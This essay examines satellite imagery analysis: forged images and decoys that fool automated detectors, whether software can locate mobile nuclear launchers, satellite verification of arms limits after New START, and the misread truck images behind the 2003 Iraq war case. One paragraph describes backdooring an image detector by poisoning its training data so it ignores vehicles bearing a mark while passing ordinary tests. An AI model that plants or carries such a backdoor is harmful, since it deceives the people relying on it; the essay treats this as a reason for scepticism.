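A state with its own satellites is fairly well protected against forged images, because a forger would have to break into its data links, ground stations or archive. A state that buys images through resellers is more exposed, because there are more places where someone could alter them. A supplier can attach a digital signature that stops matching if anyone changes a pixel afterwards, but this does not protect against changes made before signing.

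Forgery also makes genuine pictures easier to dismiss. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that generative AI lets every side cast lasting doubt on documented events. A government whose missile sites appear in a real image can call it a fake, and a forensic program with a known error rate may not settle the dispute.

### Why a second sensor raises the price

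Analysts who defend satellite monitoring reply that a deception has to hold up when compared with other images. A plywood launcher looks right in an optical image but returns a weak radar echo. Suppose an area holds 50 launchers and 50 wooden copies, and an optical detector marks 45 of each. If a radar detector then keeps 90% of the marked launchers and 20% of the marked copies, about 41 launchers and 9 copies remain, so 82% of the remaining marks are real launchers. The deceiver can add metal until radar keeps the copies as often as the launchers, which brings the share back to 50%, but this makes each copy cost more. The copies also need to be moved now and then, because a launcher that stays in the same place for six months and never has a fuel truck beside it looks odd in an archive.

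Comparison works well against forged and mislabelled images because a forger doesn't control everyone else's pictures. When images circulated of the civilian terminal at Niamey airport in Niger on fire, the satellite company Vantor checked its own imagery and found that they were fake. In 2025, a hazy picture supposedly showed bomb damage at Srinagar airport, but clear images from several other days showed no change (NDTV's *Little to show post Operation Sindoor*). Comparison can also undermine governments' claims. After India said in 2019 that its air strike had killed some 300 militants at a camp in Pakistan, Reuters found the buildings virtually unchanged from a satellite photograph of April 2018 (the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*).

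Comparing images can expose a deception, but only if the other images are available. Hvylya's *Real satellite images vanish over the Middle East*, citing *The Economist*, says Planet's two-week hold on Middle East pictures in March 2026 left the public with little to check the *Tehran Times* fake against. A week of cloud also removes the optical half of the comparison. Adding metal and an engine heater makes a decoy more expensive, but it probably still repays its cost if it draws a single cruise missile.

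### Performing for the camera

A state that knows satellites are watching can also arrange real events for them to record. For example, the garrison car park normally holds 41 vehicles, with a standard deviation of 2, and the software sends an alert when the count moves more than three standard deviations in either direction. If 25 vehicles leave at night and soldiers put out 20 dummies, the next count is 36, which is above the lower limit of 35, so the software sends no alert.

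Repeated exercises can achieve the same thing without dummies. Suppose the army fills the car park to 60 vehicles one day in four. Over a long baseline, the average rises to about 46 and the standard deviation to about 8.5, so an alert requires more than 71 vehicles. When the army fills the car park to 60 for a real attack, the software raises no alert. Keeping separate baselines for exercise days would not help, because nobody outside knows which days are exercises.

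India concealed its preparations for nuclear tests from American analysts in 1998, before today's software existed. In 1995 American officials had confronted the Indian government with satellite evidence that it was preparing a test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. India held off, but it had learned what the Americans could see. Before its tests in May 1998, crews worked mainly at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking places by morning. The tests surprised Washington, although American satellites had photographed the site.

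The absence of an alert is reassuring only to the extent that preparations at the site would have triggered one. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a state is preparing an attack, and the alert has a 1% chance of going off on a day when nothing is being prepared. If preparations would trigger it 90% of the time, a day with no alert should lower the analysts' estimate from 20% to about 2.5%. If the state hides most of its activity, so that preparations would trigger the alert only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 15%. If the state can hide everything, the estimate should stay at 20%, however many days pass without an alert.

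## Can automated analysis find nuclear forces, and would that make war more or less likely?

Hiding weapons from satellites can also help prevent a war. If a surprise attack could destroy all of a state's nuclear weapons, the state could not retaliate, and an enemy might be tempted to strike first. Russia, China and North Korea therefore keep some of their nuclear missiles on mobile launchers, heavy vehicles that carry and fire them. An attacker can't destroy launchers it can't find, so some would survive to strike back.

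Missile silos, which are concrete-lined shafts in the ground, are hard to hide. Digging one for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth (Morić and Korda, 2025, *Inspections without Inspectors*). In 2021 researchers working from open sources found 320 new silos in China (Korda, 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). Submarines are the hardest to find. They can be counted in port from satellite images, but radar doesn't penetrate seawater to any useful depth, and the researcher Sam Winter-Levy told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a search would cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Better analysis of satellite images therefore matters most for mobile launchers.

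*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) is one of the most detailed public studies of such a launcher. Li estimated from photographs that the vehicle for China's DF-31 missile was 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide and weighed about 56 tonnes when loaded. That is about the limit for an ordinary articulated lorry on Chinese roads, and Li suspected that China had accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range to meet it. The launcher covers about 60 by 8 pixels at 30-centimetre resolution, which is enough to recognise it, but at 3 metres it covers about 6 by 1, like many other lorries.

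### Why hiding may be getting harder

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known case that this protection is eroding. They argue that more accurate weapons have made silos easier to destroy, while better sensors and computers have made hidden launchers easier to find. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, and avoid reducing its arsenal.

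Automated analysis strengthens the case that mobile launchers can be found, because a search in a crisis would have to finish within hours. *AI and ISR*, an online post by a self-described newcomer to the field, argues that software can search radar images, sound recordings and radio emissions together. It adds that a moderately sized fleet of radar satellites could plausibly watch, almost continuously, most areas where mobile missiles might be. Destroying the missiles would also depend on what happens after a launcher is found.

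### From a sighting to a strike

An attacker has to detect a launcher, identify it as a launcher rather than a lorry or a dummy, and track it until weapons arrive. Automated detectors help find launchers and, if the images are sharp, identify them. Tracking depends mostly on how often satellites pass.

Li assumed that a missile fired from an American submarine 4,000 kilometres away would take 14 minutes to arrive. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction and that a warhead disables any launcher within 3 kilometres. The launcher could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time since the last sighting. Covering the circle takes at least this many warheads:

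warheads = (speed × time since last sighting ÷ 3 km)²

| Time from last sighting to impact | Radius of the circle | Warheads per launcher | Warheads for 20 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | 14 km | 22 | about 440 |
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 100 | 2,000 |
| 60 minutes | 60 km | 400 | 8,000 |

The 14-minute case assumes that the attacker watches the launcher until firing. With information that good, the United States could probably have destroyed all 20 launchers that Li expected China to have, since it had 1,632 warheads of one type on its submarines at the time, and Li reached the same conclusion. But with a delay of 30 minutes, the attack would require more than the 1,550 warheads that the New START treaty later allowed each side to deploy.

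The table overstates the number of warheads needed where there are few roads, because the attacker has to cover only the roads. The exact figures matter less than the fact that this number grows with the square of the delay, so halving the delay cuts it by three-quarters. Faster analysis would therefore help an attacker a great deal if analysts caused most of the delay, but much less if the attacker were waiting for the next satellite.

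Gaps between satellite passes also make it hard to track a launcher. If satellites pass every ten minutes, the launcher can drive 10 kilometres between images, so it could be anywhere in a circle of 314 square kilometres. With one similar lorry for every 10 square kilometres, about 31 vehicles in the next image could be the launcher. The software has to identify it again on every pass, from a new angle, and one mistake leaves the attacker following the wrong vehicle.

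A radar that follows moving vehicles continuously would avoid this problem. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald designed fleets of radar satellites and ran many simulations with random variations to estimate how often they would detect launchers. He then modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about each launcher's location grew, worked out how to cover the areas where it could be with warheads, and simulated attacks on an equal and a weaker adversary. He found that tracking the launchers would take 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, and that the system would cost a few hundred billion dollars.

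The cost, which works out at several billion dollars per satellite, is probably the part of that result most open to change. The NRO has since been building a network of many smaller satellites, though these may not be able to follow moving vehicles. MacDonald also found that countermeasures that are cheap or already available would defeat the tracking, a problem harder to overcome than cost. He therefore thought such satellites were unlikely to pose a meaningful threat to mobile missiles.

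Some of those countermeasures follow from how radar detects motion. Radar picks out a moving vehicle because its motion shifts the frequency of the echo. A launcher that stops produces no such shift, and one driving across the beam produces almost none. Crews can also park in a tunnel when a satellite approaches, or drive decoy launchers around. Li likewise doubted that the Space Radar system then proposed in the United States could track the DF-31 persistently if China took fairly simple steps against it.

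The best-known wartime search for mobile launchers, the hunt for Iraq's Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, went badly. Iraq kept firing the missiles, and the US Air Force's post-war survey could not confirm the destruction of a single mobile launcher. During the war, the Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted William Burrows, author of a book on space espionage, as saying that the United States had only one known radar satellite in orbit, which passed over the Middle East every few days. Satellites now image the same place far more often, but launcher crews still need only minutes to drive away.

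### Nearly all of them, at the same moment

An attacker who destroys 19 launchers and misses one may lose a city. The attacker must also track all 20 at once, because the first explosions would prompt the surviving crews to fire. Suppose an attacker can track each launcher 90% of the time and has a 95% chance of destroying each one it is tracking. If the launchers are independent, the attacker will be tracking all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9^20). An attack at a random moment would leave about three launchers on average, with about a 4% chance of leaving none.

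People disagree about whether three surviving launchers are enough to deter an attack. A 2023 chapter published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, describes an optimistic school that believes even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough. Pessimists can answer that missile defences might stop three missiles. In the interview with Rodriguez, Winter-Levy named stronger defences as one way to undermine retaliation. The disagreement is partly about how much risk a leader would accept, and satellite studies can't settle that.

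Submarines also limit the claim. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange that includes Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that the 2017 article gives no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are vulnerable. They therefore doubt that a new era of counterforce has begun against the United States. Their objection doesn't settle whether a state with a few launchers and no reliable submarines, most obviously North Korea, is in danger.

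Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that automating research, design and production could cut the cost of the weapons needed for a counterforce strike by orders of magnitude, and that only the United States and China could plausibly attempt it. Pimpale expected AI to be capable of much software and design work in the mid-2030s, which already looks late for software. The attacker would still have to build and launch the satellites, and cheaper design would also help the defender build dummies and tunnels.

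Jingjie He's 2026 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on attacks against automated satellite analysis raises a different doubt and calls for a culture of scepticism towards AI. It cites research on backdoors. An enemy who slips doctored pictures into a detector's training data can train it to ignore any vehicle that carries a particular mark, while it performs normally on everything else. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss this because the test pictures would not include the mark. A state relying on such a detector to attack launchers could be wrong about all of them at once, which is much worse than the independent failures in the calculation above.

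Based on the public evidence, nobody can count on finding and destroying a large, dispersed nuclear force such as Russia's. This conclusion is less certain for a small force in a small country.

### What a threatened state might do

A state may act on the fear that its nuclear forces can be found, even if they can't. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018) warned that AI, drones and satellites might let countries find and threaten each other's nuclear forces and so raise tensions. Governments rarely publish how well their detectors work. A careful planner in Beijing who can read about IARPA's ambition to eliminate strategic surprise, but can't learn that a detector misses half its targets, would assume that the software works.

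In peacetime, the safest response is to build more launchers or hide them better, but a crisis leaves no time for that. Li pointed out that China then had no effective warning system for incoming missiles, so its launchers would have to leave their bases before any attack began, once leaders judged that a crisis had become dangerous. In satellite images, launchers leaving for their own safety would look much like launchers preparing to fire.

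Suppose that 2 of the 12 launcher garages at a base are usually empty, and one morning 10 are. The rival's software correctly flags the change. Its commanders now know that the launchers will be much harder to find in a few hours, so if they are going to strike at all, they have reason to do it now. The crews moved the launchers as a precaution, but they know that doing so gave the rival a reason to hurry. Strategists call this situation crisis instability.

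A frightened government may also mount warheads that it normally stores apart from its missiles, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Each step makes retaliation more certain but increases the risk of an accident or an unauthorised launch. The most dangerous response is to fire early, and leaders who expect to lose their missiles within the hour may see little reason to wait. Lieber and Press argued in an earlier article, *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), that preventing nuclear use during conventional wars would be much harder than most analysts believed.

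A hunt for conventional weapons could start the same sequence. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An army that used detectors to find and destroy conventional DF-26 launchers would also destroy part of China's nuclear force, and Chinese leaders might think this was intentional.

Satellite monitoring can also calm a crisis, because a government that can check whether its rival's launchers are still in their garages has less need to guess. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* describes an attempt to check Russia's nuclear threats in February 2022. Free European radar images taken through cloud on 26 February, two days after the invasion of Ukraine began, suggested that only two submarines remained at the Gadzhiyevo base. Analysts usually see departures on that scale only during strategic nuclear exercises. The images supported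 the view that Russia had done more than make threats, but they couldn't show whether it was protecting its submarines, sending a signal or preparing to use them.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp return to their 2024 argument that bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks. Whether satellite analysis makes war more or less likely depends largely on whether a state uses it to learn what a rival is doing or to plan an attack. The rival usually can't tell which, unless the two sides have agreed what the satellites are for.

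### Permission to watch

The United States and the Soviet Union made such agreements during the Cold War. Their treaties referred to "national technical means" of verification, meaning a state's own tools for checking the other side, such as satellites, radars and receivers that record signals from missile tests. The phrase let both governments rely on spy satellites without discussing them in public.

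In the 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences, each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means of verification or deliberately conceal anything to defeat them. *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification* (Glaser, 2022) reproduces the exception to this rule, that neither side had to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue, but putting up a new roof to hide launchers from satellites would break the rule.

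The approach could work without inspectors. The US Senate never ratified the 1979 SALT II treaty, but both sides observed its limits until 1986, relying on satellites and other intelligence. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, has described how later treaties kept the rule, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 START treaty, which also added inspections on the ground.

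### After New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also capped deployed missiles and heavy bombers at 700, and launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not, at 800. It required data exchanges and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

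Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. In August, when the six months were up, the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported that no dialogue was under way. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, and Washington had said it wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

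The tone improved in November, but nothing binding followed. The American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, said there might be a new treaty covering all the nuclear powers, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported. A few days later, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

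Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that the American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres, created under a 1987 agreement, still link the two governments around the clock. But no arms treaty between the two countries now forbids them to hide launchers from each other's satellites. Morić and Korda estimate that without limits, both could possibly double their deployed warheads within a few years.

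### Replacing inspectors with satellites

Igor Morić, a physicist at Princeton, and Matt Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, wrote their proposal three months before New START expired. They thought Russia would not readmit inspectors soon, so they suggested an interim agreement, possibly informal, that would keep the treaty's limits and restart data exchanges. Besides not hiding its weapons, each side would help the other's satellites count them, which Morić and Korda call "cooperative technical means".

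| What the sides count | Agreed step | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Open the doors the other side chooses, at an agreed time | Whether the missile is a dummy |
| Heavy bombers | Paint a code on each that is readable from orbit | Bombers inside hangars |
| Mobile launchers | Mark them and park them in the open at base | Launchers on patrol |
| Warheads on a missile | Remove the nose cover while a satellite passes | Whether each one is nuclear |
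| Warheads in storage | Lay sand or metal chains across the access roads | A few warheads moved secretly |

Automated analysis would do the routine monitoring of air bases. Radar satellites would image the bases in any weather, and software would find, classify and count the bombers. When the sky cleared, it would direct an optical satellite to photograph their codes. Detectors suit this job much better than searching open country, because bombers are common at bomber bases and most alerts there would be correct. A person would still need to check any aircraft that seemed to be missing, because a detector with 98% recall would overlook one bomber in 50 on average.

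At storage sites, the software would compare the phase of radar echoes, the point in its cycle at which each wave returns. Undisturbed ground sends back nearly the same phase on every pass from the same orbit. A lorry that crosses sand or shifts a chain changes the phase, and the change remains detectable long after the lorry has gone. The satellite therefore doesn't have to be overhead while the lorry is there, which solves much of the problem of gaps between images.

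Satellites have more time to catch a silo being loaded. In 2000, Sandia National Laboratories estimated that loading Russia's large SS-18 missile takes about 12 hours. Equipment and support vehicles should be visible at a resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 metres, so a satellite that passes every few hours would catch the work. Checking what is inside a launcher is harder. In an image of a submarine with its hatches open, taken at 30-centimetre resolution, Morić and Korda can't tell whether the five bumps inside are missile canisters or watertight seals. Government satellites can take sharper images. One that President Trump posted in 2019 had a resolution of about 10 centimetres.

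Satellite checks are weaker than on-site inspections, but they could make up for it by being more frequent, since opening a silo door for a satellite is less trouble than hosting a team of foreign officers. Suppose a state declares 100 silos empty but has secretly loaded ten. If the other side picks 18 at random and can reliably recognise a missile, it has an 88% chance of choosing at least one of the ten. A smaller breach is harder to catch. If the state has loaded only two, the chance falls to 33%, though 50 checks would raise it to 75%.

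In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department said with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. It also said that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during part of 2024. The United States could rule out a large build-up from a distance, but it could not count warheads exactly without inspectors.

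### Objections to the plan

The main technical difficulty, listed in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), is that satellites can detect movement but can't distinguish nuclear from conventional weapons. Morić and Korda accept this for warheads but reply that a state gains little by declaring a dummy to be real, so counting everything on display gives an upper limit for that missile. This works less well for short-range weapons, which New START did not cover. Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 of them, and many of its launchers for such weapons also fire conventional missiles.

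The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, argues that an agreement covering China and small, mobile weapons would need stricter verification than New START. The Morić and Korda plan is looser. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. A few dozen hidden warheads would matter little to Russia or the United States, each of which deploys more than 1,700 by the federation's estimate, but much more to a state with a few hundred.

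Inspectors also do more than count. In Defense One (2020), people with experience of inspections described them as a constant channel of communication that builds trust between the officers who operate the weapons. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, treat remote monitoring as a possible complement to inspections. Morić and Korda agree that inspectors should return when politics allow, and want a joint commission to settle disputes in the meantime. Software makes such a commission more necessary, since the two sides' detectors will sometimes give different results for the same airfield.

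Another proposal is to use commercial images, which a government can publish as evidence of cheating without revealing what its spy satellites can do. But in 2026 Washington persuaded the satellite company Planet to withhold images of the Middle East, and other governments would expect Washington to do the same with images that embarrassed it. Any agreement would therefore have to include access to the images for all parties.

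The hardest objection to the plan is that it asks states to display weapons that survive by hiding. Morić and Korda would limit the display to launchers at their bases, and crews could remove the markings before going on patrol. Russia has accepted this kind of exposure since the 1990s, when it began declaring its mobile launchers and their bases under START, but China has never done so. As Li explained, China has relied partly on keeping others unsure how many missiles it has, and accurate counts would end that uncertainty even if launchers on patrol became no easier to find.

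## How did misread satellite images help make the case for invading Iraq?

When a government keeps others guessing about its weapons, they may believe it has weapons it doesn't. Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, but Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, partly because he wanted to look strong at home and abroad. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical weapons and was making more. They inferred the production mainly from satellite images of trucks. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, searchers found dozens of chemical munitions, all made before 1991.

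In 2004, President Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, describes the truck error in detail. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) covers much of the same material, using interviews with the analysts.

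### From a tanker truck to a weapons programme

The agencies set out their conclusions in a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint assessment they produce. An estimate typically takes three to six months, but they finished this one in under three weeks, on 1 October 2002, because senators wanted it before voting on whether to authorise war.

As late as December 2000, the agencies had seen no sign that Iraq had made chemical weapons on a large scale since the 1991 Gulf War, and they put its remaining stock at 100 tons or less. Satellite images of trucks moving loads into and out of ammunition depots from March 2002 onwards changed their minds. At about 11 sites, imagery analysts noticed signs that they associated with chemical weapons. The most important was the "Samarra-type" truck, a distinctive tanker that had regularly accompanied Iraqi chemical shipments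 in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Analysts took it for a decontamination vehicle, there in case of a leak.

At Al Musayyib, a barracks of the elite Republican Guard, one such tanker stood beside a small, guarded ammunition store while cargo trucks came and went. By the summer the trucks had gone and somebody had levelled the ground.

The commission described the reasoning that followed as a chain of four steps. The percentages in this table are invented to show how uncertainty changes from one step to the next.

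| Step | Chance that it is right, if the earlier steps are | Chance that every step so far is right |
|---|---|---|
| The images show Samarra-type trucks at suspect sites | 90% | 90% |
| The trucks are there because of chemical weapons | 70% | 63% |
| There are so many that the army must already have chemical weapons | 70% | 44% |
| For the army to have them, Iraq must have restarted production in the past year | 70% | 31% |

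Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that all four are right is only 31%. Iraq might also have been making chemical weapons unconnected to these trucks. If there was a 10% chance of that when at least one step was wrong, the overall chance of renewed production would be about 38% (0.31 + 0.69 × 0.10). Even if each step were 90% likely, the chance that all four were right would be only 66%.

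The estimate gave readers no hint of this. The agencies wrote that Iraq had begun making mustard gas and three nerve agents again, and that they had high confidence Iraq possessed chemical weapons. They had no evidence for the particular agents they named, and had picked them because Iraq had made them before. The commission called the fault "layering", which means building one assessment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first.

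### What the tanker could prove

The rest of the chain depended on the second step. A sign such as a truck is strong evidence only if it is much more common at chemical shipments than at ordinary ones. Suppose such a truck is present at 90% of chemical shipments and 60% of ordinary ammunition shipments. Seeing one then multiplies the odds of a chemical shipment by only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), which turns even odds into a 60% chance. Analysts had a rough idea from the 1980s of how often the trucks appeared at chemical shipments, but neither inquiry describes anyone measuring how often they appeared at ordinary ones.

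There was good reason to think it was high. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that the tanker could also serve as a water truck for fire safety, which any depot needs when moving explosives. In July 2002 the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, as NGA was then called, noted that the decontamination vehicle looked like something else, which the published report blacks out. The agency concluded only that analysts could not discount the vehicle as a tip-off.

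The way analysts sorted the sites made it hard to discover how often tankers also appeared at ordinary shipments. At one depot, they judged the activity possibly chemical because a tanker was present, while they classed most truck movements elsewhere as conventional. An ordinary shipment with a tanker would therefore tend to be classed as chemical and seem to confirm the analysts' reading. The 11 sites were also not independent pieces of evidence, because if the tankers were fire trucks, all 11 readings were wrong.

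The last step was weak even on the agencies' own assumptions. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that if Iraq was moving chemical munitions, it must have made the agent to fill them. But the agencies already believed that Iraq had kept up to 100 tons of agent from before 1991, and UN inspectors had found in 1998 that its old mustard agent was still of high quality. Iraq could therefore have been moving old shells without making any new agent.

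Other sources should have provided a check. The agencies had seven reports from them that Iraq had resumed production, but their own analysts did not consider the reports highly reliable. One source described a castor oil factory that could make sarin. Analysts knew that castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, but decided that the source must have meant a plant able to make both.

A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Then reports arrived from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had made up a story about mobile factories for biological weapons. The analysts reasoned that a state hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical weapons too.

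### Twice as many pictures

Analysts also believed that the truck traffic was increasing, and so concluded that Iraq had added much of its stockpile within the past year. But American satellites were also taking more pictures. Until 2000, they had photographed Iraq mainly to support the aircraft patrolling its no-fly zones. A study that year recommended paying more attention to suspected weapons sites, and imaging of those sites more than doubled in 2001 and 2002. Coverage of Baghdad and suspect sites expanded in March 2002, the same month analysts began to see more activity.

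Analysts did not know how much the satellites' coverage had changed. The commission blamed them for not understanding the limits of the images, and the people who directed the satellites for not explaining those limits. Correcting for how often each place was imaged, as Global Fishing Watch did in its count of ships, would have dealt with much of the problem.

Satellites had not regularly photographed the barracks at Al Musayyib before March 2002, because nobody had linked it to chemical or biological weapons. Analysts nevertheless assessed that Iraq had expanded its shipments there. With almost no earlier images for comparison, they could see that trucks were present in the spring of 2002 but could not tell whether that was unusual.

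The commission thought that if satellites had already been photographing a site regularly, analysts could fairly attribute a rise in sightings there to Iraq. That is true only if the analysts compared the average number of sightings each time a satellite photographed the site.

Traffic may really have risen. The commission wrote only that the increase "may have been due, at least in part" to the extra images, and it published no corrected rate. Iraq also had an ordinary reason to move ammunition in 2002, because an army that expects an air attack spreads out its stores. In September 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, noted that Iraq might be preparing for an American attack, but took this as a sign that the munitions were chemical. The agencies had watched Iraqi units disperse in much the same way after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the CIA had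 found no evidence that those munitions were chemical.

### What the searchers found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, looked for the weapons. It investigated the 11 sites linked to the suspicious shipments and inspected in depth the two with the strongest pre-war signs of chemical weapons. It found no chemical munitions at either. The group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden stock in 1991 and that there was no credible sign of later production.

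NGA then reassessed the images of Al Musayyib using the group's inspections and interviews with the barracks' former commanders. It concluded that the images showed "conventional maintenance and logistical activity rather than chemical weapons". Levelled ground could be the result of routine work. NGA could not confirm that the unusual security was connected to the special unit that supposedly guarded such weapons, and one man questioned after the war said the people in the pictures were doing odd jobs around the depot. The reassessment was inconclusive about a few of the other signs.

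The commanders had an obvious motive to deny everything, so their word alone would prove little, but the searchers also found no weapons. The commission also cited NGA's own caution that imagery alone can neither prove nor disprove a link to chemical weapons. A shell filled with sarin can look the same from orbit as one filled with explosive, and so can the trucks that carry them.

### The images reach the Security Council

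The interpretation of the trucks reached its largest audience on 5 February 2003. In *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, Powell (2003) told the members that satellite photographs were hard for the average person, and for him, to interpret. He said he would therefore explain how specialists read them, but almost nobody in the chamber could check his explanation.

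Powell began with an ammunition depot at Taji, north of Baghdad, one of about 65 such facilities in Iraq. One picture showed a security post and a decontamination vehicle, which he called "sure signs" that a bunker held chemical munitions. A second, taken on 22 December 2002 as UN inspectors arrived, showed two bunkers with the vehicles gone. He said that Iraq had cleaned up the site and that someone might have warned the Iraqis that the inspectors were coming.

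Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led the inspectors, replied nine days later in his *Briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003). He pointed out that Iraq had declared the site and would have expected a visit. The two pictures were taken several weeks apart, he said, and the movement between them could "just as easily" have been routine. He said his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections without notice and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going.

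Later in the speech, Powell showed two pictures of Al Musayyib, one from May 2002 with cargo trucks and a decontamination vehicle, and another from July in which bulldozers had scraped the ground. He said that Iraq had removed the topsoil to hide traces of chemical weapons. According to the Senate committee, the original imagery report had noted that grading the ground is a common fire precaution at ammunition depots, but Powell did not mention this to the Council.

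Powell argued that his case did not rest on the photograph alone, because a human source had confirmed that chemical weapons moved through the site at that time. That would have been the right kind of evidence, but the source was almost certainly wrong. The committee received no report from before the October estimate that linked the movements at any of these sites to chemical weapons.

Powell had a better argument about a facility linked to biological weapons, where a line of trucks appeared two days before inspections resumed. He said that analysts monitored the site regularly and almost never saw trucks there, which was a claim about normal activity at the site. He also admitted that nobody knew precisely what Iraq had been moving.

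The stockpile figure shows how the doubts disappeared over two years.

| Date and source | What it conveyed about Iraq's chemical weapons |
|---|---|
| December 2000, joint assessment | The agencies "believe" Iraq has some agent, 100 tons or less |
| October 2002, estimate, on the stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 tons and possibly 500 |
| October 2002, estimate, headline judgement | Baghdad "has" chemical weapons |
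| November 2002, follow-up memorandum | "Almost no information" on the stockpile's size, composition or location |
| February 2003, Powell's speech | A "conservative estimate" of 100 to 500 tons |

The upper figure was partly a guess based on how much agent Iraq had in 1991. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that his colleagues in other agencies had calculated it "very poorly". The headline's problems were also partly clerical. In May 2002 the White House had asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons, and staff wrote it alongside the secret estimate instead of deriving it from the finished text. When they tried to make the two match, phrases such as "we assess" dropped out of the estimate's main judgements.

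The speech didn't persuade the Council. The United Nations' *US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence of Iraq's Failure to Disarm* (2003) records that several members wanted more time for inspections. The United States invaded six weeks later without a new resolution.

### Honest error and selective use

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analyst's judgement. The analysts said senior officials had pressed them for speed and asked hard questions, but not asked for a particular answer. In 2004 the Senate committee also found no sign that pressure explained the exaggerations. The analysts who misread the trucks seem to have believed what they wrote.

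Managers made it hard for analysts to depart from the accepted view. Some analysts told the commission that their superiors rewarded judgements that fitted it. One who pressed for a new assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons after the war said he was told to leave his unit. This was also pressure, but it came from inside the agencies and sustained a belief that most of the staff already held.

Neither inquiry settled how politicians had used the intelligence. The president had not ordered the commission to investigate that, and the Senate committee postponed the question to a second phase. Democrats wanted this phase to compare officials' statements with the intelligence, while Republicans preferred to examine only the quality of the intelligence, according to Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

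The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared officials' claims with the intelligence behind them in *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*, the committee found that claims about chemical and biological stockpiles, though false, had largely matched the intelligence of the time, while claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda had not. The committee also found that, before the October 2002 estimate, statements by Bush and Vice President Cheney about chemical weapons production had left out the agencies' uncertainty over whether any was under way.

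Analysts made an honest mistake in reading the truck images, and officials used the images selectively and made the reading sound more certain. The Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq* reports that analysts in Powell's own department reviewed the speech beforehand. They cautioned that the activity around the supposed decontamination vehicle might have been an exercise with conventional explosives, at which a water truck "is common", but the passage stayed in the speech.

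Powell tried to remove doubtful claims, and nobody told him about the doubts over Curveball. He later wrote that the evidence in the estimate was mostly circumstantial. But the water-truck explanation was available in writing, and he could have included it in one sentence.

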